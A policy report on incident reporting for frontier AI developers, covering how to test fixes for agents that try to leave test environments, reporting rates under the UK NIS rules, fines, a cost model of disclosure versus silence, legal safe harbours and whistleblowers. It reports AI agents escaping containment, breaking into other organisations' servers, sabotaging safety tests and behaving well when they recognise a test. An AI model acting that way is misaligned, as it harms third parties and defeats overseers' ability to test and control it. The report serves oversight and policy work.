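An engineer can check a repaired server by repeating the old attack, but a model may behave differently each time, so one clean test is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in one run in 100, and the developer retrains it. If the retraining had no effect, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no attempt in 100 new runs. The developer would need about 300 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%, or about 30,000 if the behaviour occurred once in 10,000 runs.

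Developers can automate many test runs, but an authority needs access to the model to repeat them. The AI Office can demand access, while a state emergency office has no obvious way to get it. The model may also behave well because it recognises the test, so the authority should vary the task. It makes sense to check containment first, because an inspector can test whether a network route is closed without knowing anything about the model.

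## What makes companies report or stay silent

The NIS rules have required cloud providers to report incidents since 2018, but very few reports have arrived in the UK. The UK has the clearest figures on digital providers.

### How many reports digital providers sent

The ICO supervises cloud providers, online marketplaces and search engines as one group. The ICO (2024), replying to a freedom of information request, listed 37 reports from these companies since 2020 and none for 2018 or 2019. It judged that about half of the reports described incidents under the NIS rules. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, obtained the figures for the whole of 2024.

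| Year | Reports from digital providers | Incidents the ICO counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | 19 | 8 |
| 2024 | 11 | 5 |

Two of the three incidents from 2020 and 2021 did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, so the ICO received only one mandatory report from a digital provider in those two years.

Other sectors also reported less than the government expected. The UK Government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* counted 13 incidents across all sectors in 2019 and 12 in 2020. The original forecast was 39 a year, with a maximum of 1,348. Ali and Hicks asked each authority separately and found that the total had risen to 103 by 2024. Digital providers accounted for five of these, two of which were cyberattacks that exploited software vulnerabilities.

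Authorities across the EU received reports of 1,276 incidents in 2024, 18% more than the year before, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025). That figure covers every sector, including hospitals and banks. Telecoms companies, which report under separate rules, sent a record 188 reports, according to ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025).

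Totals like these may be unreliable. Austria's national response team, CERT.at (2026), warns that adding up national figures is misleading if countries apply the reporting rules very differently. Even one authority's figures can conflict. Britain's transport department said in 2023 that it had received no reports below the threshold, but it had told Sky News in 2021 that there were nine (The Record, *Record number of cyberattacks targeting critical IT infrastructure*, 2023).

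### Why there were so few

High thresholds are part of the explanation. The UK review concluded that they were too high and that the definition of an incident was too narrow, because it required an actual disruption to the service. The ICO's figures support this, as about half of the reports it received did not qualify. Some companies were therefore willing to report more than they had to.

When the UK cut its user-based thresholds by 85% in January 2022, the number of counted incidents stayed at two that year and rose only in 2023. Experts told The Record that the increase probably came from better awareness of the duty and better detection, and the government said it had no evidence of more hostile activity.

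Some companies may have failed to report because they didn't know the rules applied to them. In the review's survey, seven of the 13 digital providers that answered said this was not easy to work out. Lowering the reporting threshold would not make such companies report.

Supervision was weak too. By 2022, no UK authority had issued a penalty notice under the regulations, although authorities admitted that some cases had merited action. When the European Commission proposed NIS2 in 2020, it also described member states as very reluctant to penalise companies that failed to report. The Commission had little direct evidence about the cloud, since only nine digital providers answered the survey for its evaluation.

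Regular contact with a supervisor may encourage reporting. UK authorities supervised operators of essential services more actively than digital providers. In the UK survey, 45% of these operators said they had become more likely to report incidents below the threshold to their authority, compared with only one of the 13 digital providers. The sample of digital providers is tiny, and the two groups differ in other ways.

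Another possibility is that digital providers had few serious incidents. Ali and Hicks compared the 30 cyber incidents reported under the regulations in 2024 with 89 significant incidents known to the National Cyber Security Centre over a mostly overlapping period. They suggest that around two-thirds of significant incidents may be missing from the official reports. But the centre also helps organisations outside the regulations, and Ali and Hicks say the cause of the gap is unclear. Five of the 30 reports concerned a breach at the same supplier, so there were fewer than 30 separate incidents, and neither count shows how many incidents involved the cloud.

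The UK Government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment* compares the 22 incidents reported in 2021 with a survey in which 43% of businesses had experienced a breach, and concludes that many significant incidents go unreported. The conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak support for it because most businesses fall outside the regulations and many breaches are minor.

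Reluctance is the hardest cause to measure. The UK review found signs that organisations withheld reports because they feared fines. Companies in the essential sectors also told the National Cyber Security Centre about far more incidents informally than they reported to their authorities. Many of these incidents were probably below the reporting threshold, but companies may also have told the centre more because it offers help and cannot fine them. Clifford Chance (2025) adds that regulators have learned crucial details of major incidents from the press.

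The paperwork probably did not deter companies from reporting. The government estimated that a report took less than two hours of staff time and cost about £54.

High thresholds and ignorance of the duty probably explain more of the low reporting by digital providers than deliberate silence does. There are few frontier developers, and their lawyers follow these laws closely, so if they rarely report, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

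### Fines for failing to report

The maximum fines vary enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| UK NIS regulations | £17 million |
| NIS2, cloud providers above medium size | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2, medium-sized cloud providers | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
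| California | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million under the AI Act and at least €200 million under NIS2, which lets member states set higher maximums. California's limit is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

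The AI Act's fine applies to breaches of the Act, and breaking a promise in the Code of Practice may not always count as one. A signatory that hides a theft of model weights has broken the Code, but if the theft led to none of the Act's four harms, the Commission might struggle to fine the signatory for failing to report. The Commission could still fine it for giving false information in answer to a formal request.

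Besides fines, a company deciding whether to report an incident has to consider that a report can lead to an investigation, lost customers and lawsuits. According to the UK government's impact assessment, data centres have little or no incentive to declare outages, especially when their competitors publish nothing similar. AI developers are in the same position, since the first to disclose an escape may look less safe than a rival that had three and disclosed none. A reporting duty that applies to every developer reduces this disadvantage, provided rivals obey it.

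Companies are tempted to stay silent because most incidents never become public. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents do, though the share varies by industry, company revenue and type of incident.

### When silence is cheaper

A developer's decision to report an incident can depend heavily on how likely others are to discover it. In an invented example, a developer learns that its agents have broken into another company's server, and the victim hasn't noticed. Reporting will cost the developer €20 million in legal work, compensation and lost contracts. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does, it pays the same €20 million plus a fine, and loses another €30 million because customers no longer trust it.

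The table gives the average cost of each choice.

| Chance of discovery | Report | Stay silent, with a €1 million fine | Stay silent, with a €200 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €20 million | €2.6 million | €12.5 million |
| 20% | €20 million | €10.2 million | €50 million |
| 60% | €20 million | €30.6 million | €150 million |

Reporting is cheaper than staying silent only if the chance of discovery is above 39% with the smaller fine (20 ÷ 51), or above 8% with the larger fine of €200 million (20 ÷ 250). If the chance is only 5%, the fine would have to exceed €350 million to make reporting cheaper.

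These figures assume that the authority always imposes the full fine, which the UK's record gives little reason to expect. If it imposed the €200 million fine in one of every ten discovered cases, the average fine would be €20 million per discovered case, and staying silent would still cost less than reporting unless the chance of discovery exceeded 29%.

Lawmakers can also make reporting less costly. If confidentiality and legal protection halved the cost of a report to €10 million, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent when the chance of discovery was above 20% with the smaller fine, or above 4% with the larger one. A state that can fine a company only $1 million may therefore get more companies to report by making reports safer and discovery more likely than by modestly raising the fine.

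Real companies don't decide this precisely. Some will report because they want help or think it is right, while others will underestimate the risk that an employee talks. But the calculation leaves out the losses of a victim who never learns of the intrusion, and so will a company that considers only its own costs.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Outsiders revealed several of the year's best-known incidents before the developer did.

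| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | The victim disclosed it, and OpenAI identified its agents five days later |
| German wiki takeover | Independent researchers published their findings |
| RubyGems attack | The victim noticed the disruption, and researchers identified the agents about four months later |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI told the Australian government about a month after discovering it |
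| Gemini intrusions | Google told the public after a newspaper asked |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic found it and told the police |

Government evaluators also brought some of the year's incidents to public attention, according to GovAI. Developers sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents themselves without a clear legal duty. In September, for example, OpenAI published six that outsiders might never have found.

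Incident reports are normally confidential, so the authorities may have received one even when the public learned of the incident elsewhere. But OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office about the RubyGems incident. Researchers there did work that a developer with the agents' logs could have done much faster.

All six incidents in the table reached someone outside the developer who could notice them or might have records of them. A theft of weights, or an agent's sabotage of its own developer's safety tests, may leave no such witness. The known incidents therefore probably make discovery look more likely than it is.

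An authority that relies on self-reports needs other sources to check them against, and each such source also makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent. Victims can send their own reports, inspectors can compare a developer's internal list of incidents with the reports it filed, and network logs can link an attack to the agents behind it.

### What legal protection covers

A law can protect a reporting company in three ways. It can protect the act of reporting, stop others from using the report as evidence, or reduce the penalty for the failure that the report describes.

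Under the NIS Directive and NIS2, notification does not in itself increase liability. The Commission's template for reports on general-purpose models similarly states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report therefore can't be treated as a confession, but the facts in it may still help someone prove that the developer was careless.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how little such wording covers. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Nothing suggests that an incident report prompted the suit. The attack had been public for four months, and California officials had considered it below the state's reporting threshold.

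A clause like the one in NIS2, which keeps the act of reporting from increasing a company's liability, would not have blocked the lawsuit against OpenAI, because the allegation concerns its safeguards. Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI either, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. But when the victim doesn't know about an attack, the developer's report may make a lawsuit possible for the first time.

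The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a US law from 2022, offers the second kind of protection. Nobody can use a report required by the act, or documents that a company created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. A victim can still prove the same facts using logs and witnesses.

This protection would suit AI incidents well, because an engineer could describe a failed safeguard frankly without giving the other side evidence for a lawsuit. But the developer often holds the only logs of what its agents did. The protection would be fair to victims only if the developer also had to preserve those logs and courts could order it to hand them over.

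### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to punish a company or person that meets certain conditions. The best-known example is in American aviation, where NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not apply if the breach involved a crime or an accident, if it showed that the pilot was unfit to fly, or if the pilot had a proven violation in the previous five years.

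Cybersecurity researchers have recommended something similar. Ali and Hicks cite work arguing that reporting systems need confidentiality, impunity and independence from the regulator.

Waiving penalties for companies that report incidents could protect negligent ones. A developer could save money on containment, let its agents escape and then avoid a penalty by reporting the escape. Aviation law partly addresses this by limiting who is protected. EU law on aviation reporting, for example, does not protect people who deliberately broke the rules or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk.

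But the comparison with pilots has limits. A pilot who reports a mistake is an individual who could lose a licence, and usually shares the danger with the passengers. A frontier developer is a company that decides how much to spend on safety, and the harm may fall entirely on strangers. Aviation's approach therefore suits the engineer who left a network route open better than the company that did not have anyone check the route.

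A safe harbour also shouldn't take away a victim's right to compensation. The disruption harmed RubyGems equally whether or not anybody filed a report, and a regulator's promise not to impose a fine would not compensate RubyGems for that harm.

NIS2 requires authorities to treat a failure to notify as serious when they choose a penalty, and to consider how far the company cooperated. This gives a company some reason to report, but it can't predict on the first day how much credit it will get for cooperating.

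A fixed reduction would be clearer. An AI law could halve the fine for a safety failure if the developer warned the authority and any known victims within 24 hours, preserved its records and repaired the fault by an agreed date. The reduction would not apply if the developer had ignored an earlier warning about the same fault. Some negligent companies would pay less than they deserved, but the authority would learn of failures it might otherwise have missed. Developers could be fully immune from fines for near misses, since these have no victims and are mainly useful for learning how to prevent failures.

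### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal an incident when their company won't. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only because two people spoke to *The New York Times*, about 15 months after staff heard of it. A safe way for employees to report to an authority might have been quicker and would have kept the details out of the newspaper.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of network security law, and since August 2026 it has covered the AI Act too. Whistleblowers can go straight to an authority without telling their employer first. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

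California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. This protection covers only staff whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

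The state's narrow definition of an incident therefore limits whistleblowing as well. An OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki takeover would have struggled to argue that messages on a dormant website threatened a catastrophe, or that SB 53 required the company to report them. The EU directive is broader because it also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without clearly breaking it.

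Whistleblowers can make silence much riskier for a company. Suppose each person who knows about an incident has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 5%. If 100 know, it is about 39%. In the earlier example, reporting became cheaper than silence at roughly that probability, even with a €1 million fine.

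A company could respond to whistleblower protection by telling fewer people about an incident, which would also make the incident harder to investigate. Protecting contractors and outside testers would make this secrecy less effective, since they may see an incident before the developer's own staff do. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers contractors, while SB 53's special protection covers only employees.
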